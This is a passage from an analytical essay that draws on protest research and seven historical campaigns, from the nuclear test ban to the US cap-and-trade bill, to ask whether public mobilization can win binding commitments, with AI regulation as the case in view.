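Trippenbach and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They expect American policy to favour the technology industry by default unless there is large-scale mobilization, so they want campaigners to raise the issue's salience. They support this with a count of nearly 300 interest groups that have won a measurable policy change in the United States since 1945. The count is good evidence that organised groups can win, but it doesn't show that the public was paying attention when they did.

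Low attention can also help the public. In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which requires an 85% cut by 2036 in the production and consumption of hydrofluorocarbons, strong greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The requirement is precise and the EPA enforces it, so it is binding. Few voters can have known about the act, which was part of a spending and pandemic relief bill of more than 5,000 pages. President Trump signed it while he was repealing other climate rules. The act shows that binding law does not always need public urgency.

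The chemical companies, however, had substitutes to sell and lobbied for the law. Quiet politics gave the organised interests what they wanted, which in this case, unusually, was lower emissions. Coal companies had no such reason to support a limit on carbon dioxide, and it is unclear whether any large AI developer would gain from a strict rule as the chemical companies did.

Attention can also lose a bill votes. The political scientist Frances Lee found that US senators divide more along party lines on an issue once the president takes it up. A proposal that both parties could accept in committee may become unacceptable to one of them after a month of news coverage. For climate, this harm has mostly been done already, because the parties are far apart. Attention would do more harm to an issue on which the parties have not yet taken sides.

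### Studying protest with the weather

Ideally, researchers would measure a protest's effect by holding rallies in randomly chosen towns and comparing them with towns that had none. Rain on the day of a protest comes fairly close to this experiment because it keeps people at home and is unrelated to local politics, as long as the places compared were equally likely to get rain.

Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used this idea to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement against federal spending and taxes. On 15 April 2009, the deadline for filing federal tax returns, somewhere between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended rallies in more than 500 places. The study covers 2,758 counties and compares those that had at least a tenth of an inch of rain that day with those that stayed dry, allowing for how often each has rain in April. Rain roughly halved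 attendance. Places that stayed dry differed in several ways over the next year and a half:

| Outcome | Difference where it stayed dry |
|---|---|
| Share of the population voting Republican for the House in 2010 | 1.04 points higher (average 15.0%) |
| Republican share of the House vote, by county | 1.55 points higher |
| House members' 2010 score from the American Conservative Union, out of 100 | 3.2 to 4.3 points higher |
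| Chance that a Democratic House member retired before the 2010 election | 9.4 points higher |

The difference in scores is about one extra conservative vote out of the 24 that the American Conservative Union, an advocacy group, counted that year. Rain on other dates between 1980 and 2008 never produced a combined effect as large as the rain on the day of the rallies.

To get an effect per protester, the method divides the difference in votes by the difference in attendance, with both measured as percentages of the population:

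$$\frac{1.04}{0.082} \approx 12.7$$

Each additional protester therefore seems to have brought in about a dozen additional Republican votes. This estimate is less reliable than those in the table because it assumes that rain affects elections only by reducing the crowd. Madestam and colleagues acknowledge that rain may also have led to worse speeches, shorter rallies and less press coverage, in which case the estimate per protester is too high. In a review of weather studies, the political scientist Jonathan Mellon listed nearly 200 variables that earlier research had linked to the weather, any of which could be another way for rain to affect an outcome. The retirement figure is also fragile, since only about 12 of the 256 Democrats retired and a few different decisions would have changed it a lot.

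The most useful finding for campaigners is that the effect did not fade. The gap in voting records was slightly wider in 2010 than in 2009. If rallies had only informed politicians about local opinion, later polls and letters would have corrected the false impression left by a wet day, and the gap would have shrunk. Madestam and colleagues think the rallies mattered because people met at them. Interviews by other researchers support this, since many local Tea Party groups began with organisers who first met at a rally or another protest. A rally late in a movement's life, among people who already know one another, would presumably do less. The Tea Party also had the easier job, because it mostly wanted the government to stop doing things.

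### The long effects of Earth Day

Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, used rain on the first Earth Day, 22 April 1970, to look for effects that take decades to appear. They compared that day's rainfall with answers to a General Social Survey question, asked from 1977 to 1993, about whether the country spent too much, too little or about the right amount on the environment. Among the 5,161 respondents who had been under 20 on Earth Day, 74% said too little. For every extra 4 millimetres of rain where they lived, that share was about 3 percentage points lower. Across all 18,370 respondents, the effect disappeared once Hungerman and Moorthy controlled for local conditions.

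An effect only on the young makes sense, because schools and colleges held many of the events. In Albion, Michigan, a geology student named Walt Pomeroy led a clean-up of the Kalamazoo River. He later founded a confederation that grew to represent more than 100 student environmental groups, and then became a regional vice president of the National Audubon Society, a bird conservation group. He might have done all this without Earth Day, which is why the study used rainfall to estimate the event's effect.

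They also found that counties with more rain on Earth Day in 1970 had more carbon monoxide in the air over the next two decades and more babies born with congenital abnormalities in the 1980s. These results are harder to accept. The estimated effect on abnormalities is large for one day's rain, at 0.3 percentage points for every ten millimetres, when the average rate is about 1%. The carbon monoxide result is not statistically significant at the usual level with all the controls included. There is also little direct evidence that rain kept people away from Earth Day, and it comes mainly from a 1973 survey of about 1,300 young adults, of whom only 48 said that they had joined a demonstration in 1970. The findings on attitudes are the most believable of the three, since they appear in the age group that took part most and do not appear for rain on the days around Earth Day.

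Comparing counties cannot show whether Earth Day helped pass the Clean Air Act, because the act applied to rainy and dry counties alike. The comparison misses any effect the crowds had on Congress as a whole. Every study that compares places has this limitation, and it probably makes protest look weaker than it is at the national level, where most binding commitments are made.

### Peaceful and violent protest

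In a 2020 article, the political scientist Omar Wasow asked whether the tactics of Black-led protests in the 1960s affected white voters. He compared each county with itself over the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972, counting it as exposed if a protest with at least ten participants, or ten arrests, had taken place within 100 miles in the two years before an election. To be fairly sure he was measuring white voters, he repeated the analysis with counties that were at least 90% white. Exposure to peaceful protest raised the Democratic share of the vote by about 1.6 percentage points, while exposure to violent protest lowered it by 2.2 to 5.4 points.

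Organisers choose where to protest, which can bias comparisons between counties, so Wasow also used rain to estimate the effect of the 137 violent protests that followed the assassination of Martin Luther King in April 1968. Where rain had made unrest less likely in the week after the killing, Democrats did better that November. Wasow estimated that a nearby violent protest reduced the Democratic vote by 5.6 to 7.9 points. Rain earlier in April, before King's death, had no such effect, nor did rain later in the month, when there was little unrest. But ordinary comparisons of the same counties gave a loss of only 1.6 to 1.8 points. Because the two methods differ by a factor of three or more, the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Even the smaller loss could have mattered, since Nixon won the national vote by less than one point. In Wasow's simulations of the election without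 the violence, Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat, won about three times in four.

The evidence on peaceful protest is weaker because Wasow had no rainfall test for it. Civil rights leaders chose Birmingham and Selma partly because they expected the local police chiefs to lose their tempers on camera, so these cities differed from other places. His evidence on attention partly makes up for this. About 5% of Americans named civil rights as the country's most important problem in December 1962, and 48% did in mid-1963, after the Birmingham campaign. Climate change has never come near that figure. Wasow analyzed about 275,000 front-page headlines and the record of debates in Congress, and found that a rise in peaceful protest helped predict later headlines and speeches about civil rights. This doesn't prove that the protests caused them, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the protests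 merely followed what politicians were already saying.

The results may apply less well today. Blei, writing in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, quotes the political scientist Ryan Enos, who points out that racial politics has changed since the 1960s and that the destruction then was far greater than in recent unrest. Enos and two colleagues had found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot increased local support for spending on public schools. The effect of violence in Congress was also mixed. A week after King's death, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1968, which included a provision against rioting that conservatives had wanted.

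### School strikes and German voters

The Fridays for Future school strikes may be the protests most like a future campaign on AI, because the harm was mostly in the future and many of the strikers were too young to vote. For a 2022 working paper, Marc Fabel and colleagues collected information on nearly 4,000 climate protests in Germany in 2019 and used mobile phone data on journeys to estimate how many people had travelled to a protest from each area. Areas with more strikers then gave the Green Party more votes in state and national elections, in 2019 and afterwards.

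Areas with many strikers probably had greener parents to begin with. The study used several methods to remove this difference, but none isolates the effect of protest as cleanly as using rainfall does. It also relied on phone location data, which can't distinguish strikers from shoppers with certainty. Still, its explanations for the effect are plausible: children changed their parents' minds, local newspapers wrote more about the environment, and Green politicians posted more about the climate.

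The strikes may have influenced most German voters in 2019 through conversation at home and local news. This resembles what Madestam and colleagues concluded about the Tea Party and differs from the common picture of protest as a message to the government. If so, the effect also depended on the new voters having a party to support. Germany elects its parliament by proportional representation, so a few more percentage points for the Greens mean more Green seats. In the United States, where the winner takes each district, the same shift might not gain a party any seats.

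### Radical flanks

Campaigners disagree about whether a movement's radical flank, its more extreme or disruptive wing, helps the cause or gives people an excuse to reject it, and experiments suggest that both can happen. Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff reported in 2020 that people who read about extreme tactics, such as blocking traffic or damaging property, supported the protesters less than people who read about moderate tactics.

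Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested how a radical group affects support for a moderate group in the same movement. In two online experiments with 2,772 Americans, one on animal rights and one on climate, participants read about a moderate group. Some also read about a second group in the same movement, which was either moderate or radical. The first group's description never changed, but people supported it more when the second group used radical tactics such as destroying property. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect. The moderate group seems to have gained support because it looked less extreme next to the radical one, and participants identified with it more.

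Participants read a short text and answered at once, so the experiments can't show whether the effect lasts, or whether it reaches people who see only the blocked road on the news and never hear of the moderate group. A British study examined a real campaign. In November 2022 Just Stop Oil, a group that wants an end to new oil and gas projects, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues (2024) surveyed a representative sample of 1,415 people before the campaign and again afterwards. Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group.

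The study had no comparison group of people who were not exposed to the protests, and people who started following news about Just Stop Oil may have been warming to environmental groups anyway. The increase was small, and supporting a charity is very different from supporting a law. Support for climate policies did not clearly change, which is mildly good news for radicals because critics had predicted a backlash against those policies.

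Two of those authors work at Social Change Lab, the research group that wrote Waging Nonviolence's article on the missing AI safety movement. The article credits another disruptive group, Extinction Rebellion, with getting the British Parliament to adopt the phrase "climate emergency" in 2019. The timing makes this plausible, because the group blocked roads and bridges in London that April and the House of Commons approved a climate emergency motion on 1 May. But the motion was not binding. A binding net-zero emissions target became law that June, and the government had asked its official advisers to study such a target in October 2018, a few weeks before Extinction Rebellion's first large protests.

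### The 3.5% figure

Extinction Rebellion's stated aim is to mobilize 3.5% of the population. The number comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who with Maria Stephan compiled data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. In a 2013 talk, Chenoweth added that no campaign in the data had failed when at least 3.5% of the population actively took part at its peak. In the United States today, 3.5% would be about 12 million people.

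All of these campaigns wanted to overthrow a government, drive out an occupying power or create a new state. Such campaigns succeed largely by getting soldiers, police and civil servants to stop obeying, which is more likely when the crowd contains their own relatives and neighbours. A campaign for a carbon limit or an AI law instead needs the government to stay in place, write a complicated rule, and enforce it for decades against companies that would like it repealed. The 96.5% of people who stayed at home can also vote. A commenter quoted in *When do protests affect policy?* (2017), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, observed that clear examples of protest changing events are easier to find in dictatorships, as in Eastern Europe in 1989, than in democracies.

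The 3.5% figure has problems even when applied to revolutions. Few campaigns have ever reached it, so the rule depends on a small number of cases, and most successful campaigns won with fewer people. Crowds also grow when a regime is already failing, so the regime's weakness may partly explain the size of the crowd. In a 2020 paper, Chenoweth described the figure as a rule of thumb about the past and named two campaigns that failed despite passing it, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain from 2011.

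New Zealand shows how easily a policy campaign could misread the 3.5% figure. By the organisers' count, 170,000 people joined a climate strike there in September 2019, about 3.5% of the population. Six weeks later Parliament passed a law setting emissions targets for 2050. But the bill had been before Parliament since May and had already passed its first reading almost unanimously.

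## Which campaigns produced binding commitments?

Britain's 2008 climate act began as a two-page draft by the campaign group Friends of the Earth. New Zealand later took much of the design of its 2019 climate law from that act. By the summer of 2007, about 170,000 people had backed the group's campaign, which was less than 0.3% of the British population and far short of 3.5%.

Five binding commitments are useful to compare: the British act, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 and a Dutch court judgment of 2019. Two large American campaigns, for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s and for a cap on carbon emissions in 2009–10, produced no binding commitment. All seven cases can be compared on what the harm was and who could see it, who would pay for the remedy, what campaigners demanded, who organised, and whether the result lasted.

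### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded hundreds of nuclear weapons in the open air after 1945. The fallout contained strontium-90, a radioactive element that the body absorbs much as it absorbs calcium. It fell on pasture, passed into cows' milk and settled in children's bones. In 1958 a citizens' committee in St. Louis, working with scientists at Washington University, began asking parents for their children's baby teeth, which gave them a tangible connection to fallout they could not see. The committee eventually collected about 300,000 teeth.

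According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Incisors in the heartland*, the average St. Louis child born in 1963 had 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as one born in 1950. That figure can't have helped pass the treaty, because children born in 1963 kept their baby teeth until about 1969. The early results, from 1961, could have helped, since they already showed a rise among children born in the early 1950s. Eric Reiss, a physician at the university, presented findings to the Senate. When Kennedy announced the treaty, he spoke of children "with cancer in their bones". PeaceVoice's *Baby teeth collected six decades ago will reveal the damage* treats this as a sign that the uproar had reached him.

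The campaign against nuclear testing won a narrower ban than it had sought. Groups such as the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) and Women Strike for Peace wanted all testing to end. In *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*, the historian Wittner describes public concern in those years as a larger wave than the one after Hiroshima. But a total ban needed inspectors to tell underground tests from earthquakes, and the Soviet Union would accept only two or three inspections a year. The talks stalled on this point, according to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency. In May 1963, 34 US senators proposed a partial ban that left out underground tests, which removed the need for inspectors. The negotiators then finished in 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

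Public alarm was one of several causes of the treaty. American documents published by the National Security Archive show that officials worried about world opinion, their allies, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and co-founder of SANE, was a go-between for Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In Wittner's account, which OpEdNews also published, Cousins wrote part of the speech that opened the way to the talks. Not all of the public wanted the treaty, and Kennedy spent two months winning over frightened voters and a divided Senate, which approved it by 80 votes to 19.

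The three governments kept their promise. The treaty has no enforcement body, but each could detect the others' explosions in the air. France and China did not join and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively. Strontium-90 in baby teeth fell by half in about four years, while underground testing increased, as EBSCO notes. Wittner thinks pressure for a full ban faded because people no longer worried about fallout, as the thermostat model would predict. Governments did not agree on a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and it is still not in force.

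### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere and let in more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. No one had yet observed any damage, but many Americans stopped buying spray cans, and in 1975 the company that makes Johnson's wax stopped using CFCs in its cans. The boycott was easy to join because pumps and roll-ons worked about as well. The federal government banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Industry went on using them in refrigerators, foam and solvents, and resisted further limits for years.

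The Natural Resources Defense Council sued the EPA in 1984 for failing to regulate CFCs further. The lawsuit led American producers to expect rules at home whatever other countries did, so a treaty that also bound their foreign competitors looked better than no treaty. Their trade association endorsed international limits in 1986.

The ozone hole over Antarctica, which British scientists reported in 1985, gave the public something to picture, but it influenced the Montreal Protocol negotiators less than people often assume. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later wrote that it played little part in the talks because scientists had not yet settled its cause.

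The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and gave poorer countries ten more years. Members could not import the chemicals from countries that stayed out, so those countries would lose customers. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in 1990 on a complete phase-out and on a fund to help poorer countries pay for it, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for rich countries forward to 1996.

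Unlike the test ban, the Montreal Protocol became much stricter after a weak start, probably because companies that had paid to develop substitutes gained from strict rules. Every country has since joined, and world production of CFCs has fallen by about 99%. Scientists detected new emissions of one CFC in 2018 and traced much of them to eastern China. Emissions of that CFC fell again within about two years.

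### The Mine Ban Treaty

Six organisations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. They asked for a complete ban on one kind of weapon, anti-personnel mines, which armies could replace with other weapons and which few companies depended on. These mines kill farmers and children long after a war ends, and photographers could show the victims. Diana, Princess of Wales, walked through an Angolan minefield for the cameras in January 1997.

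UN talks on anti-personnel landmines worked by consensus, so any large military power could block a ban, and in 1996 they produced only tighter restrictions. That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban. Governments that supported a ban wrote the text among themselves and rejected an exception the United States wanted for Korea. In Ottawa 122 countries signed, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). The United States, Russia and China have never joined.

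Members of the Mine Ban Treaty must destroy their stocks of landmines within four years and clear their minefields within ten, though they can ask to extend the clearance deadline. No court or inspectorate enforces these obligations. Governments report to the UN, and the campaigners check on them in an annual survey, the Landmine Monitor. Recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to nine a day in 2013. According to the mine-clearing charity MAG, the treaty also served as a model for the 2008 ban on cluster munitions.

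The landmine ban is now weakening. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left, most recently Poland in February 2026. Finland plans to restart production, with a target of a million mines (Newdick, 2026, *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms*). Ukraine says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war, but the treaty does not allow suspension, and a country at war cannot leave until the fighting ends. The Landmine Monitor counted at least 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2025, about 19 a day.

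The Swedish defence research agency's *Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?") examines Finland's decision to leave the mine ban treaty. It lists political change in Finland and the United States among the causes, but puts most weight on what Finns learned about Russian tactics from the war in Ukraine. Finland had joined only in 2012, when mines seemed dispensable to its government, and left when they no longer did. This broke no rule, since the treaty lets a country at peace leave on six months' notice.

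### The UK Climate Change Act

Climate change was getting little attention in Britain in late 2004, when two Friends of the Earth campaigners, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, thought of a climate law. According to Carter and Childs's *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*, Worthington had noticed that British emissions had stopped falling while the government kept publishing strategies. She objected to targets for a single distant year because emissions could be as high as the government liked until then. She wanted a legal limit on total emissions for each five-year period, like the Kyoto Protocol's.

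The Big Ask campaign demanded a law that would cut emissions by at least 3% every year, but left open how to cut them. Friends of the Earth even avoided ruling out nuclear power, because a quarrel about it would have distracted people. No industry could therefore tell what the bill would cost it, and some energy companies signed a letter in favour of annual targets.

Other groups were doubtful at first, so Friends of the Earth closed many of its own campaigns to pay for this one. Its volunteers worked constituency by constituency. They had found that around 200 postcards usually persuaded an MP to sign a parliamentary petition for the bill. Constituents lobbied 620 of the 646 MPs in person, and 412 MPs signed. Radiohead's singer, Thom Yorke, drew in younger supporters. The organisers had hoped to sign up 15,000 people by the end of 2007, but they had about 130,000 a year before that.

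The government still resisted a climate bill until the opposition backed one. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005, was using the environment to soften his party's image, and on 1 September 2006 he shared a platform with the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a bill. The environment secretary, David Miliband, said privately that Labour couldn't be the only party against the idea, and within six weeks he had promised legislation. MPs passed the bill in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3.

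Childs helped to run the campaign, so claims about its influence need outside support. Miliband credited Friends of the Earth on the day the government announced the bill, and the BBC's political editor did the same. Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025) reports that Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, gives more of the credit to Cameron, whose enthusiasm let Miliband win over a sceptical Treasury. Both accounts could be right, because Cameron needed a proposal to adopt and the campaign had one ready.

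The Climate Change Act set a target of cutting emissions by 80% by 2050, which Parliament raised to net zero in 2019. It also requires ministers to set five-year limits, called carbon budgets, 12 years ahead, rather than the annual targets campaigners wanted. An independent Climate Change Committee advises on the budgets but can't impose anything. Courts have more power, and the High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plan for meeting its budgets was unlawful. Friends of the Earth took part in both cases and explains its use of the law in *How the Climate Change Act helped us hold the government to account* (2022). Each time, the court ordered the government to write a better plan but did not order a cut in emissions.

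Britain has met its first three budgets, by margins of 1%, 14% and 15%, according to the government's guidance page *Carbon Budgets*. The recession, the pandemic and the end of coal power helped. The seventh budget, for 2038–42, requires emissions about 87% below their 1990 level. The House of Commons approved it on 24 June 2026 by 329 votes to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). The day before, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026), the Lords had voted 61 to 60 for an amendment that regretted the budget's effects on energy prices and industry but did not stop the order. The Climate Change Committee's *Response to Parliament passing the Seventh Carbon Budget into law* says the priority now is delivery.

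The consensus of 2008 has nonetheless broken down. The Conservatives promised in October 2025 to repeal the act, and Reform UK, a populist party that was then leading in the polls, wants to abandon net zero. The UK News' *The UK government has set a target of an 87% cut* reports that both parties called for more North Sea oil and gas in the dispute over that target. UK Parliament's *Ten Minute Rule Motion* (2026) lists a Conservative motion for a repeal bill on 2 September 2026, although bills of this kind hardly ever become law. Paul (2026), in *Cop out?*, reported in November that the cost of living had displaced the environment as a concern for voters and many politicians. The act is still in force, but any government with a majority in Parliament could repeal it.

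### The Urgenda judgment

In 2013 the small Dutch foundation Urgenda and 886 citizens sued the Netherlands for doing too little about climate change. They asked for national emissions to be cut to at least 25% below the 1990 level by the end of 2020. The state could not easily dismiss that figure, because it was the bottom of the range that the UN's climate scientists had given for rich countries, and an earlier Dutch government had aimed for 30%. The government expected a cut of about 17%.

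In 2015, a court in The Hague ordered the Dutch state to make the 25% cut in emissions. The state appealed twice and lost both times, finally in the Supreme Court in December 2019. It argued that Dutch emissions were too small to matter, a common excuse for free riding. The judges ruled that every country must do its part, because dangerous climate change threatens the right to life and the right to private and family life.

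The state narrowly complied. It closed one coal plant early and limited how much the others could burn. Emissions in 2020 were about 25% below the 1990 level, helped by the pandemic and a mild winter. They rose back above the limit the next year, but this broke no order because the judgment covered a single deadline. Among the seven cases, Urgenda is the clearest example of a binding commitment that required little public urgency. Its supporters didn't need to win an election or hold mass protests, and opponents could not lobby the judges.

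### The nuclear freeze

Up to a million people gathered in New York on 12 June 1982 to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. The defence analyst Randall Forsberg had drafted the proposal two years earlier, calling for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with each able to verify that the other had stopped. Polls found about 70% in favour, and in November 1982 voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that held a referendum.

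The US House of Representatives passed a non-binding nuclear freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, and the Senate rejected one that autumn. Walter Mondale supported the freeze in the 1984 presidential election and lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan.

Forsberg's demand was easy to state, but it asked for a great deal. It would have ended new weapons programmes that employed people in many congressional districts, and it offered the armed forces no substitute. Congress couldn't grant it, because a freeze required a treaty. That needed the agreement of both Reagan, who said a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage, and the Soviet government, which American voters could not remove. The test ban campaign had also needed both governments to agree, but in 1963 both leaders already wanted a treaty.

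The freeze movement may still have had an effect. Reagan spoke more gently about the Soviet Union from early 1984, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit, while other historians give it to Gorbachev. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

### The American cap-and-trade bill

A bill the House passed in June 2009 would have cut American greenhouse gas emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. Companies would have needed a permit for each ton they emitted, and could have traded them. The bill ran to more than 1,400 pages, partly because it divided free permits among the industries whose support it needed. The Senate gave up on a companion bill in July 2010 without a vote.

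In *Naming the Problem* (2013), the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol blamed the campaign's strategy for the failure of the US cap-and-trade bill. The main group behind the bill was the US Climate Action Partnership, an alliance of large companies and environmental organisations. According to Harvard Magazine's summary of her argument, *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), the alliance concentrated on deals in Congress and did little to energise supporters. It knew that Democrats from coal and oil states would vote no, and expected its corporate members to win Republican votes to replace theirs. Republicans didn't support the bill, because by then their own activists and voters mattered more to them than business did.

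Skocpol contrasted the climate campaign with the campaign for Obama's health-care law, which passed in March 2010. A coalition called Health Care for America Now had organised in the states and pressed from what she called the "left edge of the possible", asking for more than Congress was likely to give. The comparison also helps her answer people who blamed the climate bill's failure on the recession or Obama, since the health law passed in the same recession and under the same president. Nonprofit Quarterly adds that the business-friendly approach failed to impress the far-right Republicans elected in 2010, but they took their seats six months after the Senate had given up on the climate bill.

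Theda Skocpol's report started an argument among climate campaigners. In Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight*, the climate journalist David Roberts agreed that the root cause of the bill's defeat was the radicalisation of conservatives, but added that hardly anyone in Washington had seen it coming. That makes the environmental groups look less foolish, but it also leaves open whether a grassroots campaign would have done any better against the same opposition. In Grist's *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, Skocpol wrote that she had meant to place the episode within these larger political trends.

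The Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013) blamed the policy itself, which it said was designed to hide the price it put on carbon. It argued that opponents called cap and trade a tax anyway, and supporters had no visible benefit to point to. Skocpol liked a rival Senate bill that would have auctioned the permits and returned most of the money to households, so the two accounts differ partly in emphasis. Bill McKibben, the founder of 350.org, objected in Grist's *Beyond baby steps* that getting a bill through Congress is at best half the battle. He argued that half a health-care law still treats patients, but a small carbon price this late would achieve little.

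Skocpol explains convincingly why the alliance's plan failed, but she is less convincing about what would have worked. The health law also got no Republican votes, and it passed because all 60 senators in the Democratic caucus supported it. Democratic senators from coal states had local reasons to vote against the climate bill, and health care had no equivalent problem. The Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 didn't help the climate bill, although it looked like a classic focusing event. The Senate bill offered more offshore drilling to win votes, and the explosion made that offer an embarrassment.

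### Why some commitments last

Twelve years later Democrats did pass a climate law, though their majority was narrower and the climate movement was no larger. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 reached the Senate floor after weeks of private talks between the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia, the Democrat most protective of coal. It passed 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie. Official forecasts put its climate and energy spending at roughly $370 billion over ten years, mostly in tax credits for wind and solar power, batteries, electric cars and home improvements.

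The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was barely a binding commitment to cut emissions. The Treasury had to pay anyone who qualified for a credit, but almost nobody had to emit less. The main exception was a charge on methane leaks from oil and gas operations.

Supporters of the Inflation Reduction Act expected its spending to protect it. Most of the new factories were in Republican districts, and in March 2025, 21 House Republicans wrote to defend the law's tax credits. Nearly all of them then voted for the budget law of July 2025, which cut the credits back. Credits for electric cars ended that September. To qualify for credits, wind and solar projects had to start construction within a year of the budget law or be running by the end of 2027. Congress also delayed the methane charge until 2034.

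Other parts of the Inflation Reduction Act survived, including credits for nuclear power, geothermal energy, large batteries and carbon capture. Most of these had the support of Republicans or established companies. The political scientist Eric Patashnik argued in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that a reform lasts when it breaks up the coalition that opposed it and gets companies to make investments that depend on it. The act had less than three years to do this, and many of its factories were unfinished. DuPont and its rivals had about as long between the signing of the Montreal Protocol and its first tightening, but their competitors everywhere faced the same rule, and trade measures penalized any country that left.

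Subsidies are also more exposed to repeal than limits, because tax credits count as a cost in the federal budget. Republicans could use the savings from repealing them to help pay for tax cuts, but repealing a pollution limit frees no such money. Democrats had passed the law 51 to 50 in 2022 through a budget procedure that avoids a filibuster, and Republicans used the same procedure to undo it by the same vote in 2025.

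A commitment's initial popularity seems to matter less than what a country would lose by abandoning it. Hardly any MPs voted against the British act, yet repeal would take only a simple majority. Governments can leave the mine treaty on six months' notice, and five did so once they thought they needed mines. No country has left the Montreal Protocol, since one that did would lose trade and gain access to chemicals it no longer needs.

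### Comparing the seven

| Campaign | Harm, and who could see it | Who would pay | Demand | Main organisers | Result | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Fallout in milk and teeth, visible to parents | Weapons programmes in three countries | An end to nuclear tests | Scientists, SANE, women's groups | Treaty on all but underground tests, 1963 | Yes, but tests moved underground |
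| Ozone | Thinning ozone, visible to scientists and on satellite maps | A few chemical companies | Limits on CFCs | Scientists, lawyers, officials | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Yes, and it became stricter |
| Landmines | Deaths and lost limbs, visible in photographs | Armies and a few manufacturers | A complete ban on one weapon | Coalition of charities, Canada | Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Partly, as five countries have left |
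| Big Ask | Climate change, mostly visible in data | Nearly everyone, later | A law with yearly cuts | Friends of the Earth | UK Climate Change Act, 2008 | So far, under threat of repeal |
| Urgenda | Climate change, mostly visible in data | The Dutch state and coal plants | A 25% cut by 2020 | A small foundation | Supreme Court judgment, 2019 | Met once, then the deadline passed |
| Nuclear freeze | A possible nuclear war | Arms programmes in two countries | A halt to all new nuclear weapons | Local groups across the US | Non-binding House resolution, 1983 | Nothing binding to last |
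| Cap and trade | Climate change, mostly visible in data | Most of the economy, from the start | A cap with tradable permits | Environmental groups and large companies | Passed the House only, 2009 | Nothing binding to last |

Five features often come up in explanations of campaigns that produced binding commitments: a harm that people can name or picture, a narrow demand, few parties who would have to pay, a substitute for whatever the law would restrict, and a body to enforce the law. The seven cases have these features to different degrees.

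| Campaign | Named harm | Narrow demand | Few payers | Substitute | Enforcement body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ozone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Landmines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Big Ask | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Urgenda | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Nuclear freeze | Partly | No | Yes | No | None planned |
| Cap and trade | No | No | No | Partly | Planned |

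A narrow demand is the only feature that appears in all five successes and in neither failure, but this result depends on what "narrow" means. The British act and the American bill both set a limit on most of a country's emissions, and the American limit was weaker. The British act was narrower only because it didn't specify who would have to do what, so nobody had to oppose it yet. It may therefore have succeeded partly by delaying the argument over costs, which arrived in the 2020s. AI Impacts recommends being narrow in a different way, by staying out of unrelated disputes, because a movement loses some supporters with each position it takes on another subject. Friends of the Earth's silence on nuclear power fits this advice.

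A named harm helped to produce the three treaties but was not necessary for the two climate successes. It is more surprising that the burden in the successes fell on only a few companies or armies, because according to Olson's theory, small groups with a lot to lose are the best at defending themselves. The availability of substitutes probably explains this. A few companies or armies that can switch to something else are easy to bargain with and watch, but a few that can't switch will fight, as coal companies and weapons makers did.

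An enforcement body seems to matter more for whether a commitment is kept than for whether it is made. Courts made the British government write new climate plans, and the Montreal Protocol's members could follow up suspicious emissions. The test ban held without an enforcement body because nobody could hide an explosion in the atmosphere, but nothing stopped countries from leaving the mine ban.

### What seven cases can show

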